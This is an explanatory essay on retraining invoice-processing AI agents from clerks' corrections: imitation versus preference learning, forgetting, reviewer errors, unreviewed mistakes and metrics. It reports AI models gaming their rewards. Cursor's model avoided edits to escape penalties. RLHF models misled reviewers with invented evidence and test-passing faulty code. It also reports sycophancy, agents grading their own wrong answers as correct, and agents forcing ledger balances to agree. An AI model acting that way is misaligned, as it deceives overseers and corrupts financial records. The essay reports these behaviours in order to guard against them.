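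Preference learning doesn't lead the model to T2 either. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve, so we shouldn't expect the trained model to do much better than those answers.

Cost learning gives the agent's output a cost of 1 because the clerk changed one field. If this clerk never checks tax codes, the cost model will learn that outputs with the packaging account need no editing, whichever tax code they contain. Under any of the three methods, the model needs a record of somebody correcting T1 to T2.

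### How many corrections, and how complete

Misra and colleagues compare each trained model with the best model, defined as the one that needs the least editing once the penalty for departing from the old model is counted. They then prove how many records each method needs to come within a chosen margin of the best model.

The lowest chance that a user edits an output all the way to the best answer is called γ. One round of editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the distance between the agent's outputs and those of the best model. If γ is 0.9, no more than a tenth of the distance remains, but if γ is 0.2, up to four-fifths may remain. A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce the edited outputs. More records bring it closer to those outputs, but it can still end up as far from the best model as they are.

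For preference learning, the theorem has no such remainder, because even a partial improvement is still a step in the right direction. The theorem does require three things. The log must cover enough of the outputs that a new model might produce. Users must edit consistently, so that they are more likely to change y into y′ than the reverse, in exact proportion to how much the best model favours y′. Finally, γ must be above zero. The clerk who never checks tax codes fails this last condition, because none of the clerk's edits would ever reach T2, so the guarantee no longer holds.

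In the theorem for cost learning, the number of records needed grows with the complexity of the cost function and with the difference between the best model and the old one, but doesn't depend on γ. Cost learning therefore needs relatively few records when a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of a few features, predicts how much people will edit.

Repeated retraining can close the gap that imitation leaves, because reviewers start from better outputs each time. In an appendix, Misra and colleagues analyse a schedule in which each cycle trains on edits to the latest model's outputs. With γ at 0.5, each cycle halves the remaining gap but needs about four times as many records as the one before. With γ at zero, the gap may not shrink at all.

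### Combining the methods

Since each method has a different weakness, Misra and colleagues also tried two combinations. The early ensemble trains one model on the sum of two objectives, with a constant λ that sets the weight of imitation:

L_preference(π) + λ L_imitation(π)

The late ensemble keeps several trained models and chooses one for each new case by the edits that users have made so far. After trying each model once, it picks the one with the lowest value of:

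C(π)/N(π) − α √(log t / N(π))

C(π) is the total cost of the edits made while model π was in use, N(π) is the number of rounds in which it was used, and t is the current round. The first term is the model's average cost. The second makes an allowance for models with few trials, so that one unlucky draft doesn't rule a model out, and α sets the size of that allowance. In accounts payable, this would mean sending some invoices to a model that already looks worse than another.

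### What happened in the tests

Misra and colleagues used the two writing tasks from Gao and colleagues' work on CIPHER, with new source texts and a smaller agent, Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. The logs held 20,000 examples for summaries and 10,000 for e-mails. The researchers made each log twice, once with a thorough editor that applied every preference for a document and once with a partial editor that applied only some. They then tested the trained models for 200 rounds, always with the thorough editor, and repeated each test three times.

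The table gives the mean edit cost, which is the edit distance in words divided by the length of the agent's response. Lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | E-mails, thorough edits | E-mails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
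| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For each task, the untrained model's scores in both columns come from the same test, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.49 gives some idea of the noise.

How well imitation worked depended heavily on how thoroughly people edited. On summaries, imitating thorough edits reduced the cost from 0.95 to 0.54, but imitating partial edits made almost no difference. This fits the theorem about γ. Preference learning alone improved summaries when it used partial edits. When it used thorough edits, it made summaries worse than no training did, which the theorems don't explain. Models trained with the preference objective, including the early ensemble, tended to repeat text until they reached their length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before measuring, but the model that learned preferences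 from thorough edits still did badly on summaries.

On e-mails, preference learning alone had the lowest average cost. After thorough edits, its cost was 0.337 against 0.344 for the early ensemble, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, and the order reversed when a different language model played the test user. After partial edits, its lead was much larger and held with both simulated users. So no method was best throughout, and a company couldn't have known in advance which one would suit its own logs.

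The late ensemble should help with that problem, but the evidence for it is weak. It chooses among three trained models, and on e-mails with thorough edits it did no better than the worst of them, imitation, partly because it spends some rounds trying worse models. Misra and colleagues emphasise that it had the smallest worst-case shortfall across the four settings, at 0.159, but the early ensemble's was almost the same, at 0.161.

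### From e-mails to ledger accounts

Training a model to imitate clerks' corrections suits invoice coding because an invoice usually has one right ledger account and one right tax code, whereas an e-mail can be good in many ways. A clerk who changes an account will usually change it to the right one. A whole record is less reliable than a single field. If each of four coding fields is right after review 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right on only 81% of invoices. Developers can reduce the effect of these errors by training on each field separately and leaving out fields that nobody checked.

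Even when there is one right value, the invoice may not show it. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, the software found only 64% of the invoices that belonged to the directors' loan account. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) gives other examples, such as contracts that change how a company should treat an invoice, special rules for late fees, and costs that several properties share. If the training record contains only the invoice, two invoices that look identical can have different right values. The model then learns how often each value occurs, but not when to use it.

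Preference learning carries the extra risk that the right account becomes less likely even as the objective improves. Suppose the old model gives the right account a probability of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.60, and training changes these to 0.20 and 0.02. The objective has improved because the right account is now ten times as likely as the wrong one, instead of half as likely. But the other accounts now have a combined probability of 0.78, so the agent will probably choose one of them.

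Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes it to pairs of answers with similar meanings, and correcting one invoice field produces a very similar pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) disputes that a small edit distance generally predicts displacement, and finds that similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers is a better predictor. It also notes that displacement is especially harmful when only a few answers are correct, which is the case in invoice coding. Adding imitation to the training objective should help because it directly raises the probability of the clerk's version. That may be why the early ensemble did so much better than preference learning on summaries.

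A company could also have too little data. One with 1,000 invoices a month would need 20 months to log 20,000 records, and most of those would probably be approvals rather than corrections. A vendor can combine the logs of many customers, but those customers have different charts of accounts and coding rules.

### Checking the corrections before training

Airbnb retrained a model on edits made by its customer-support staff. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes short notes while a staff member helps a customer. The staff member can correct the notes, and the model reads the corrected notes before writing the next one, so a correction takes effect immediately in the current case. Airbnb also saves the original and edited versions for later retraining.

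The researchers didn't assume that every edit was an improvement, since some reflect personal taste or one unusual case. They processed the log in three steps:

1. A language model checks whether the edited note is correct and complete, and people review a sample.
2. If the note fails, a more powerful language model rewrites it.
3. A language model and human reviewers compare the versions before and after the edit, and keep the pair only if the later version is clearly better.

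The model was trained on 8,000 examples with ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning in one objective, much as the early ensemble does. On 1,200 conversations, the overall score rose from 0.879 to 0.885. Nearly all of the gain came from completeness, which rose from 0.824 to 0.842, while truthfulness was already at 0.995. The gain is probably not due to chance, but it is small. An earlier round of training on 30,000 specially prepared examples had raised the overall score from 0.787 to 0.879.

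Another language model, GPT-4o, produced the scores. Wu and colleagues compared its judgements with an expert's on 522 cases. GPT-4o did better than their human annotators, but the expert agreed with only about 41% of the truthfulness errors it flagged. Wu and colleagues also report that staff spent 3% less time on each case. That figure comes from comparing notes written during the conversation with a summary written at the end, so it doesn't measure the benefit of learning from edits.

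The retrained model's overall score was slightly higher than GPT-4o's 0.876. The researchers estimated that a model of its type would cost $100,000 a year to run, compared with $475,000 for GPT-4o.

A similar filter might make the half-corrected box invoice usable for training. The checking model could detect that T1 is wrong, replace it with T2, and pass on the corrected version. But it would need the company's tax rules. If it has them, the agent could use the same check before the clerk sees the invoice.

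### Retraining every day

Vendors of invoice software retrain much more often than these experiments did. PredictAP retrains daily, according to *Learning from Accountants* by Mirek Riedewald, who works with the company. He considers the speed of learning a central design problem. If the model changes too quickly, one unusual invoice or one mistake by an accountant can affect later coding. If it changes too slowly, people have to correct the same error several times. He expects the share of invoices that need substantial human work to shrink over time, but gives no measurements of PredictAP's accuracy before and after retraining.

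Daily updates also differ from the repeated training that Misra and colleagues analysed, because each of their batches is much larger than the last, while a company's invoices arrive at a fairly steady rate. A day's corrections may include only one or two for a particular account, so a developer would probably need to train on older records too.

Sage Intacct's *Best practices to train AI for smarter automation* describes another 24-hour cycle. The software learns only from transactions that a user posts or submits for approval, not from drafts. The guide advises users to correct a wrong prediction instead of deleting the transaction, to change existing invoice lines instead of deleting them and adding new ones, and to spread their entries over several days. If the software's confidence in its choice of ledger account is low, it uses the supplier's default account. Users still have to review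 accounts and tax codes before posting.

The coding-software company Cursor retrains even faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company can release a new version of its programming model every five hours. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model's parameters, and tests the new version before releasing it. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

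Cursor's training method resembles cost learning and shows one of its dangers. Cursor's model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The researchers noticed it was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward. An invoice agent that learns to minimise corrections could similarly hold difficult invoices for a person even when it has enough information to code them.

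### What retraining makes a model forget

A model that learns new coding rules can get worse at other work, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning by training a small language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then testing it on unrelated tasks. Scores on the unrelated tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially as the model improved on the new task through imitation, especially when that task was mathematics.

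They found that they could predict forgetting from how far the new model's outputs had moved from the old model's on the new task. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the new task's contexts:

KL(π_0 ‖ π) = Σ_y π_0(y|x) log[π_0(y|x) / π(y|x)]

π_0 is the old model and π is the new one, and the divergence is zero when both give every output the same probability. In the language-model experiments, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because the model learns from outputs it already produces. In another test, a small image classifier trained by imitation forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the training answers to keep the divergence as small as possible.

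This is mildly encouraging for training on corrections. A corrected invoice is mostly the agent's own output, with one or two fields changed, so imitating it should change the model less than imitating an entry a clerk wrote from scratch. But the experiments didn't test edited outputs.

Later work supports part of this account. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting with imitation across several tasks and models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found the same in a 3-billion-parameter model, although the model learned the new task faster by imitation. It also found that the divergence between outputs doesn't fully predict what a model forgets.

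Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) are less worried. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, they examined nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods in common use, and found that imitation and reinforcement learning caused similar forgetting. Models that could already follow instructions forgot little when developers gave them a small amount of extra training. Shenfeld and colleagues tried dozens of training settings, some presumably harsher than a careful developer would use for a released model, which may explain part of the disagreement. However, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that even short training on a small dataset is likely to cause forgetting.

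That paper recommends replay, which mixes older examples with the new ones, and a penalty for moving away from the old model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites evidence that smaller adjustments at each training step also help. For an invoice agent, replay would mean training on last year's correctly coded invoices alongside this week's corrections. Someone would have to remove old examples whenever the company changed its accounting rules.

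Harmon and colleagues also measure forgetting by counting the items that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, separately from those that it newly gets right. Suppose an agent codes 920 of 1,000 old invoices correctly before retraining and 930 afterwards. The net gain is ten, but the agent may have corrected 50 earlier errors and made 40 new ones.

### Withdrawing a bad update

Tests before release don't catch every fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please its users. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited this behaviour.

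The update did well in the standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday in April 2025. By Sunday the fault was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

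Suppose an accounts clerk's mistaken correction enters the training log on Monday and someone discovers the resulting error on Friday. Restoring Monday morning's model removes the error but also loses every good correction made since. To keep those, developers have to delete the bad record and retrain the restored model on the remaining corrections. If the bad record stays in the log, the next update may bring the error back. The company also has to find the invoices that the faulty version coded, because restoring the model doesn't correct entries already in the ledger.

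## When does a correction teach the wrong lesson?

A correction records what one person did to one invoice on one day. An agent that reuses it relies on that person having been right and on the next invoice needing the same treatment. Sage Intacct's training guide says that every correction makes later predictions more accurate, but this is true only if both conditions hold.

### When the reviewer is wrong

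Suppose the agent correctly codes an invoice for boxes to packaging, and a clerk new to the company changes the code to office supplies. The agent now has a record that counts against the right answer. An approval can also mislead the agent, if the clerk accepts a wrong code without noticing.

Suppose the agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers fix 35 of these, miss 15, and introduce errors into 5 invoices that were correct.

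| | Agent was right | Agent was wrong | Total | Misleading records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved | 945 | 15 | 960 | 15 of 960 (1.6%) |
| Reviewer corrected | 5 | 35 | 40 | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

A correction is eight times as likely as an approval to be misleading, but there are three times as many misleading approvals. A second person could recheck all 40 corrections in half an hour, at the 45 seconds per document that *MADP* reports. Finding the 15 misleading approvals means rechecking all 960 approvals, or 64 for each error. Until someone does, the system stores those 15 invoices as confirmed examples.

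The harm each kind does depends on the training method. Preference learning ignores approvals, so one in eight of its lessons is wrong. Imitation uses all 1,000 records, of which 20 are wrong, but wrong records can be concentrated in one part of the work. If the agent gives all 20 invoices from one supplier the wrong tax code and reviewers correct only 5, the wrong code will outnumber the right one by three to one in the agent's records for that supplier.

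The example also assumes that reviewers change only 5 of the 950 correct invoices, or 0.5%. If they changed 4%, they would make 38 wrong corrections, more than the 35 right ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, reviewers of the 1,000 invoices would catch 22 errors and dispute 95 correct entries. Invoice reviewers should do better, because a tax code is much less a matter of opinion than teaching quality, and because the experts often left a rating alone even when they disagreed with it. But when 95% of the agent's work is right, even a careful reviewer can produce a poor set of corrections.

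Stored errors spread because agents copy them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output closely resembles the stored output. They compared four rules for what to store, using agents that answered questions from health records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

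| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its starting cases | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new case as well | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| New cases that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| New cases with the right result | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. On the driving task, even filtering cases with a language model was worse than adding none. For the last row, the researchers used the correct answers to decide what to keep, so it shows what a perfect reviewer could achieve.

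Testing rules before use, as ESCROW does, also guards against reviewers' mistakes if experts have decided the correct answers to the test cases. *AskALCF* (2026) describes this kind of testing in a support system for supercomputer users. The system's developers tested twelve changes against a fixed set of 150 expert-labelled turns of conversation and rejected nine. The three accepted changes raised agreement with the experts from 108 turns to 123. On the 52 turns that the developers hadn't used to propose or choose changes, agreement rose from 35 to 40. A senior accountant could create a similar test set for invoices by carefully coding 150 old ones.

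### Exceptions and personal habits

A correction that is right for one invoice can be wrong as a general rule. *Inside the Noise* (2026), another essay by Mirek Riedewald, mentions companies whose policy is never to pay late fees but that make exceptions. Suppose a clerk adds a $25 late fee to the box supplier's payment to end a dispute. An agent that learns from this may start paying late fees to that supplier every month, or to every supplier.

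The simplest remedy is to offer a choice between "this invoice only" and "from now on" next to the corrected field. The company must also decide who may choose the second option. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a similar division for agents that serve outside clients. A client may change the requirements of the current job, but only the person whom the agent represents may change its standing rules. In accounts payable, any clerk could correct an invoice, but only a manager could turn the correction into a rule. This would also make it harder for someone to plant a false rule.

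Habits are harder to spot than exceptions because they recur. *More Than Meets the Eye* notes that different clerks may code similar invoices differently. If one clerk puts boxes under packaging and another puts them under shipping costs, the agent will learn the habit of whoever handles more of these invoices. If they handle equal numbers, the coding may switch back and forth, and each clerk will keep correcting what the agent learned from the other. A writing assistant can keep a separate memory for each user, but a company has to code similar invoices the same way in its ledger. The software could detect such conflicts, show both invoices to a manager, and store the manager's decision as a rule.

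Some reviewers also make corrections more readily than others. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked tables of emissions data that AI had filled in. Those with a more negative attitude to AI made more corrections, including more wrong ones, while those who liked it let more errors through. The sceptics were more accurate overall. A company that trains an agent on every correction therefore gives extra weight to its most sceptical clerks. This may help the agent avoid errors that other clerks would miss, but it also trains the agent on more wrong corrections.

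### When the policy has changed

Suppose the company charges boxes to general overheads until 30 June and to the cost of goods sold from 1 July. The June corrections were right when the clerks made them. In July they still outnumber the new ones, and they are also the closest matches the agent can find, because the supplier and the product haven't changed.

Xiong and colleagues addressed this by deleting records that had led to poor results when the agent used them, along with records it seldom used. Together with selective storage, this raised performance by an average of ten percentage points over storing everything. But this method requires knowing which results were good, and a wrong ledger account can go unnoticed until the audit. A finance department does know when its policy changed, so it can put a start and an end date on each rule and stop the agent from using older cases in the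 affected accounts.

Deleting the old rule may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a deleted rule can return. When the agent follows a rule, its actions are recorded in memory, and a language model later infers the same rule from those records. If 300 invoices coded to overheads remain in memory, the model is likely to infer again that boxes belong under overheads.

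Their solution is to keep the records but no permanent rules. For each task, the agent retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or writes guidance that it discards after the task. The researchers tested this method with three language models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. It had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type. With one model, the agent succeeded at 96.0% of household tasks, compared with 84.7% for an agent that stored rules.

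This design doesn't fully solve the problem, because the 300 old invoices can still influence the temporary guidance. It also makes oversight harder for a finance department, because a manager can find and correct a stored rule but can't easily inspect guidance that exists only while the agent processes one invoice.

### When the reason is missing

Sometimes a correction depends on something the agent never saw. *Inside the Noise* gives the example of a repair bill that doesn't state which property the work was for, because the repairer told the company by phone. A clerk enters the right property. From the documents alone, the agent can learn only that this repairer works at that address, or that it should fill in an address even when it has no evidence for one.

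Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, found that such corrections are common in medicine. They studied 30,000 patient visits in which software drafted the notes and a clinician edited them. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the software's inputs didn't support. The clinicians may well have been right, since they had examined the patient or talked to colleagues.

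To test what training on such edits does, the researchers built a dataset of hospital discharge summaries. Small language models wrote the drafts, and GPT-5.5 edited them to match the summaries that clinicians had written for the same patients. Training on the raw edits made three models include more of what clinicians considered important, but it also lowered their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 2.32 to 2.14 for one model, from 3.39 to 1.94 for another and from 2.92 to 1.95 for the third. The models had learned to add details that weren't in the patients' records.

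Jeong and colleagues then reversed every unsupported edit before training. The models kept much of the improvement in coverage, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a small check on ten patients, nurse practitioners judged the trained model's summaries at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases. When the model was trained on the raw edits instead, they judged its summaries less well supported than the untrained model's in eight cases.

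A similar filter would suit the property address. If the clerk's value appears nowhere in the invoice, the e-mails or the order, the software can leave the correction out of the training data and ask for the missing document. The filter is less useful for ledger accounts, which are internal codes that rarely appear on invoices. It also doesn't reliably remove corrections that reflect personal habits. When Jeong and colleagues asked three experts whether edits reflected personal preference, all three agreed on only 16 of 25 edits, and the filtering software matched their majority view on 13.

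When a correction comes without a reason, it is also unclear how widely it applies. If the agent learns from the change from 100 boxes to 105 that it should pay every invoice in full, it will overpay. *Learning from Accountants* suggests showing the reviewer a counterexample, a very similar-looking invoice that somebody coded differently. After the box correction, the software might show an earlier delivery where the company returned the surplus and paid only for what it had ordered. The clerk can then answer "we kept these", which gives the agent the missing condition. The essay calls finding good counterexamples an open research problem.

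Requiring a reason for every correction could lead people to miss more errors. In the emissions experiment, some participants had to supply the right value whenever they marked an entry as wrong. They made fewer corrections than the others, missed more errors and wrongly changed fewer correct entries. If requiring a reason has the same effect, the invoice example would have fewer than 5 wrong corrections but more than 15 hidden errors. It may be better to ask for a reason only when the agent is about to apply a lesson to many other invoices.

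### Mistakes that nobody reviews

Many companies don't want people to check every invoice. According to *Learning from Accountants*, PredictAP now sends invoices to reviewers when its model is least certain about the supplier, the property or the ledger account. This saves time but creates a problem researchers call selective labels. The agent learns the right answer only for the cases people check, and those cases differ from the rest.

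Suppose the agent is confident about 800 of 1,000 invoices, and reviewers see only the other 200. It gets 30 of the 200 wrong and 20 of the 800. Even if reviewers catch all 30 errors, they don't correct the 20 they never see. If the software treats posted invoices as approved, the agent will use those 20 as examples of correct work.

The company's error figures are also wrong. It can divide 30 errors by the 200 doubtful invoices it reviewed and get 15%, or by all 1,000 invoices and get 3%, but the true rate is 5% because the unreviewed invoices contain another 20 errors. If the agent learns from its corrections and makes only 10 errors on the doubtful invoices, the second figure falls from 3% to 1%, and the agent would seem to have eliminated two-thirds of its errors. The true rate falls only from 5% to 3%, and nobody sees two-thirds of the remaining errors.

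Learning can compound a clerk's mistaken correction. If the correction leads the agent to code several later invoices the same way, it will find more and more matching cases, and its confidence may rise until those invoices no longer go to review. Complaints from outside reveal some of these errors, but suppliers are probably more likely to report being underpaid than overpaid. To get an unbiased estimate of the error rate, the company also has to review a random sample of the cases in which the agent is confident.

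### How fast should the agent learn?

A simple model puts numbers on the trade-off in learning speed that Riedewald describes. Suppose the agent keeps a score s between 0 and 1 for a new ledger account, starting at 0, and uses the account once s exceeds 0.5. After each reviewed invoice it updates the score:

s_new = s_old + η (x − s_old)

Here x is 1 if the reviewer's final version uses the new account and 0 if it doesn't. The learning rate η sets how much one invoice counts.

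| Learning rate η | Corrections needed before the agent switches |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 7 |

At a setting of 0.6, a single mistake or exception changes how the agent codes the next invoice. At 0.1, one odd invoice has no visible effect, but after a policy change, clerks must make the same correction for seven months if the supplier bills monthly. No setting suits both policy changes and mistakes, because the first correction looks the same in either case.

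The agent can do better if it has more information than the correction itself. A rule from a manager could take effect at once, while an unexplained correction could take effect only after a second one like it. In the meantime, the software could show the clerk both accounts on the next similar invoice and ask which is right. This takes the clerk a few seconds and keeps one doubtful correction from changing the ledger.

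### Why fewer edits can mean worse work

Misra and colleagues aim to keep the total edit cost low, which is a reasonable goal for a writing assistant. But in accounts payable, a single wrong digit in a supplier's bank account number has an edit distance of one and could send $1,932.00 to a stranger.

Counting wrong fields is a little better, but it can also mislead. *Inside the Noise* describes an invoice with two charges, each belonging to a different property. If the software swaps the properties, its accuracy is 0% when measured by how many lines are correct, but 100% when measured by how many of the expected property and account codes appear anywhere on the invoice.

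A more serious problem is that the number of corrections also depends on how many errors people notice. In the example of 1,000 invoices, reviewers made 40 corrections. If they had caught 40% of the errors instead of 70%, they would have made 25 corrections, and the agent would have seemed much better despite making the same 50 errors. Training an agent to avoid corrections can therefore reward it for making errors less noticeable.

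In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this can happen without anyone intending it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well on an automatic reward that stands in for people's ratings. The researchers applied it to one model that answered questions about long texts and another that wrote programs. They then paid people to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

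After training, people approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers and 14.3 points more of the programs, but hardly more of either were correct. Among outputs that were wrong both before and after training, people accepted about 24 points more of the answers and about 18 points more of the programs. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The programming model had been rewarded for passing two simple tests, and it learned to write faulty programs that passed the kind of tests people usually run.

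These were small models by today's standards, and the reviewers were short of time. An agent that proposes only a ledger code also has little room to persuade a reviewer. The danger is greater when an agent explains its proposals, because rewarding it for approvals could teach it to add a reassuring note such as "price agreed with purchasing" whether or not anyone had agreed the price. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which included a reward based on users' ratings, suggests that the problem isn't limited to small models.

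Researchers have since looked for remedies. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of wrong outputs among those people judged correct. In the invoice example, this is the 15 hidden errors among 960 approvals. Participants judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only reasons for the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. For the box invoice, the agent could state both that the warehouse received 105 units and that the order was for 100.

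*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) changes the training instead. The model reads a label that describes how strict its evaluator is, so that at test time developers can ask for work that would satisfy a strict one. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, down from 47.9%, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But the method worked in only six of nine training runs, and in the other three the model stayed as agreeable as before. An accounts department could similarly label its records to distinguish a quick approval from an auditor's check, although nobody has shown that this works for invoices.

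### Evidence that doesn't share the agent's errors

Some agents grade their own work before storing it, without waiting for a person. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4-mini and 41% for the larger GPT-5.4. The agent then relies on these answers when it meets similar questions, and can produce and store more wrong answers as a result.

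Asadolahi and colleagues argue that a separate checker's verdicts can correct such a memory only if they meet two conditions. The verdicts should correlate highly with whether the stored answers are right. The checker's errors should also have almost no correlation with the errors in the agent's own grades of those answers, because a checker that makes the same mistakes as the agent will confirm the answers that need correcting.

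One study tested several checkers on 300 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. At the start, the correlation between the stored grades and the truth was 0.22.

| Checker | Correlation with the truth | Correlation with the agent's bias | Grades and truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Larger GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
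| Check against outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

A more powerful model from another company helped only slightly, and averaging three models was no better. Looking up outside evidence worked well. Cheng and colleagues point out that the same logic applies to any set of checks. If two tests each let through 20% of harmful rules, only 4% pass both when the tests' errors are independent, but the second test adds nothing when both fail on exactly the same rules.

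A second language model that reads the same PDF is a weak check on the box invoice, because a misleading layout may confuse both models. The warehouse's count is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the invoice. A human reviewer who opens the goods receipt also adds independent evidence, but one who reads only the agent's explanation may repeat its mistake.

Imperfect checks can still help. In a second experiment, an agent wrote database queries to answer 1,534 questions. It got 52.4% right without a memory and 54.0% with a memory it graded itself. Asadolahi and colleagues then marked down stored queries that failed to run, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. Accuracy rose to 56.9%, averaged over two runs. These checks miss many errors, but about 90% of the queries they flagged were wrong. If marking down a wrong record gains g and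 marking down a good one loses h, a check helps when the share of its flags that are right exceeds h/(g + h). If the gain is three times the loss, more than a quarter of the flags must be right. Similar checks for invoices could flag a stored entry whose account no longer exists or whose lines don't add up to the total.

The same paper models how errors build up when an agent learns from its own stored results. Let p be the share of trusted records that are wrong, e₀ the agent's error rate with a clean memory, and κ the amount by which wrong records raise that rate. Let ℓ be the share of wrong outputs that get into memory as correct, and s the share of right outputs that do. The memory settles where:

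p = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s), with e = e₀ + κp

For the database agent, this predicted that 45% of trusted records would be wrong, close to the observed 42%. Without feedback from memory to new errors, the prediction would have been 28%.

In the invoice example, e₀ is 0.05, and reviewers approve nearly all the correct outputs but miss 15 of 50 errors, so ℓ is 0.30. The formula gives 1.6% without feedback, as before, and 1.8% with the database agent's κ of 0.38, so the hidden errors barely compound. If nobody reviewed anything and the agent stored every result as correct, its error rate would rise from 5% to 8.1%, and the same share of its records would be wrong. The κ for invoices could be quite different, but in this model even reviewers who miss three errors in ten prevent most of the build-up.

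## How reliable are agents at accounts work today?

An agent's errors can build up even if it never learns from them, because many steps in accounts work depend on earlier ones. The month-end close, for example, is the routine of reconciling the accounts and settling the month's figures. Suppose a close has 100 steps, each depending on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors occur independently, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

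Errors do less damage when invoices are processed separately. *MADP* reports 98.5% accuracy after human correction. At that rate, a company with 100,000 invoices a year would get 1,500 wrong, but those errors wouldn't affect the other 98,500.

### How one error spreads through the ledger

The ledger links one month to the next. If B_n is what the company owes a supplier at the end of month n, I_n the invoices it recorded that month and P_n the payments it made, then:

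B_n = B_(n−1) + I_n − P_n

If the agent records January's box invoice at $1,840.00 and the company pays the correct $1,932.00, the recorded balance will be $92.00 too low. It will still be off by that amount in December, even if the agent handles every later invoice perfectly.

If a January invoice is recorded in the wrong ledger account, an agent that uses past invoices as its guide will probably repeat the mistake. If the supplier bills $1,932 every month and the agent repeats the mistake each time, the company will have $23,184 in the wrong account by the end of the year.

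Old errors are also hard to trace. When the supplier's February statement differs from the ledger by $92.00, no February transaction explains the difference. An agent told to make the two agree might record $92.00 as bank fees. The totals would then match, but a second account would be wrong, and the mismatch that pointed to the original error would be gone.

In July 2025, the AI research company Penrose tested agents on a year of a real business's finances, in a benchmark called AccountingBench (Public Accountant, *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*). *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) adds that the business was a software company and that Penrose compared the agents' books with a qualified accountant's. Accuracy fell as the months went on, and when models couldn't find the cause of a difference, they forced the balances to agree.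 AccountingBench covers only one company, and its models are now more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to how accurate agents are today. But the errors accumulated because of how a ledger works, so any errors a better model made would accumulate too.

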